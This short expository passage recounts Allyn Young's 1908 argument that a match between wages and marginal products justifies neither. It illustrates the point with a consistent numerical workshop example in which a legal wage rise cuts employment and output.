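Allyn Young, who wrote the chapters on distribution for a 1908 textbook, had already explained why a match between wages and marginal products does not justify either. He argued that if a law raised wages by half, employment would fall until marginal products had risen to match. In the workshop, the wage would rise from 4/9 to 2/3. With the same 8 units of capital, employers would keep only 8 of the 27 units of labour, and output would fall from 18 to 8. Labour would receive 5.33 and capital 2.67, which again add up to the whole output. Workers who kept their jobs would still earn their marginal product.
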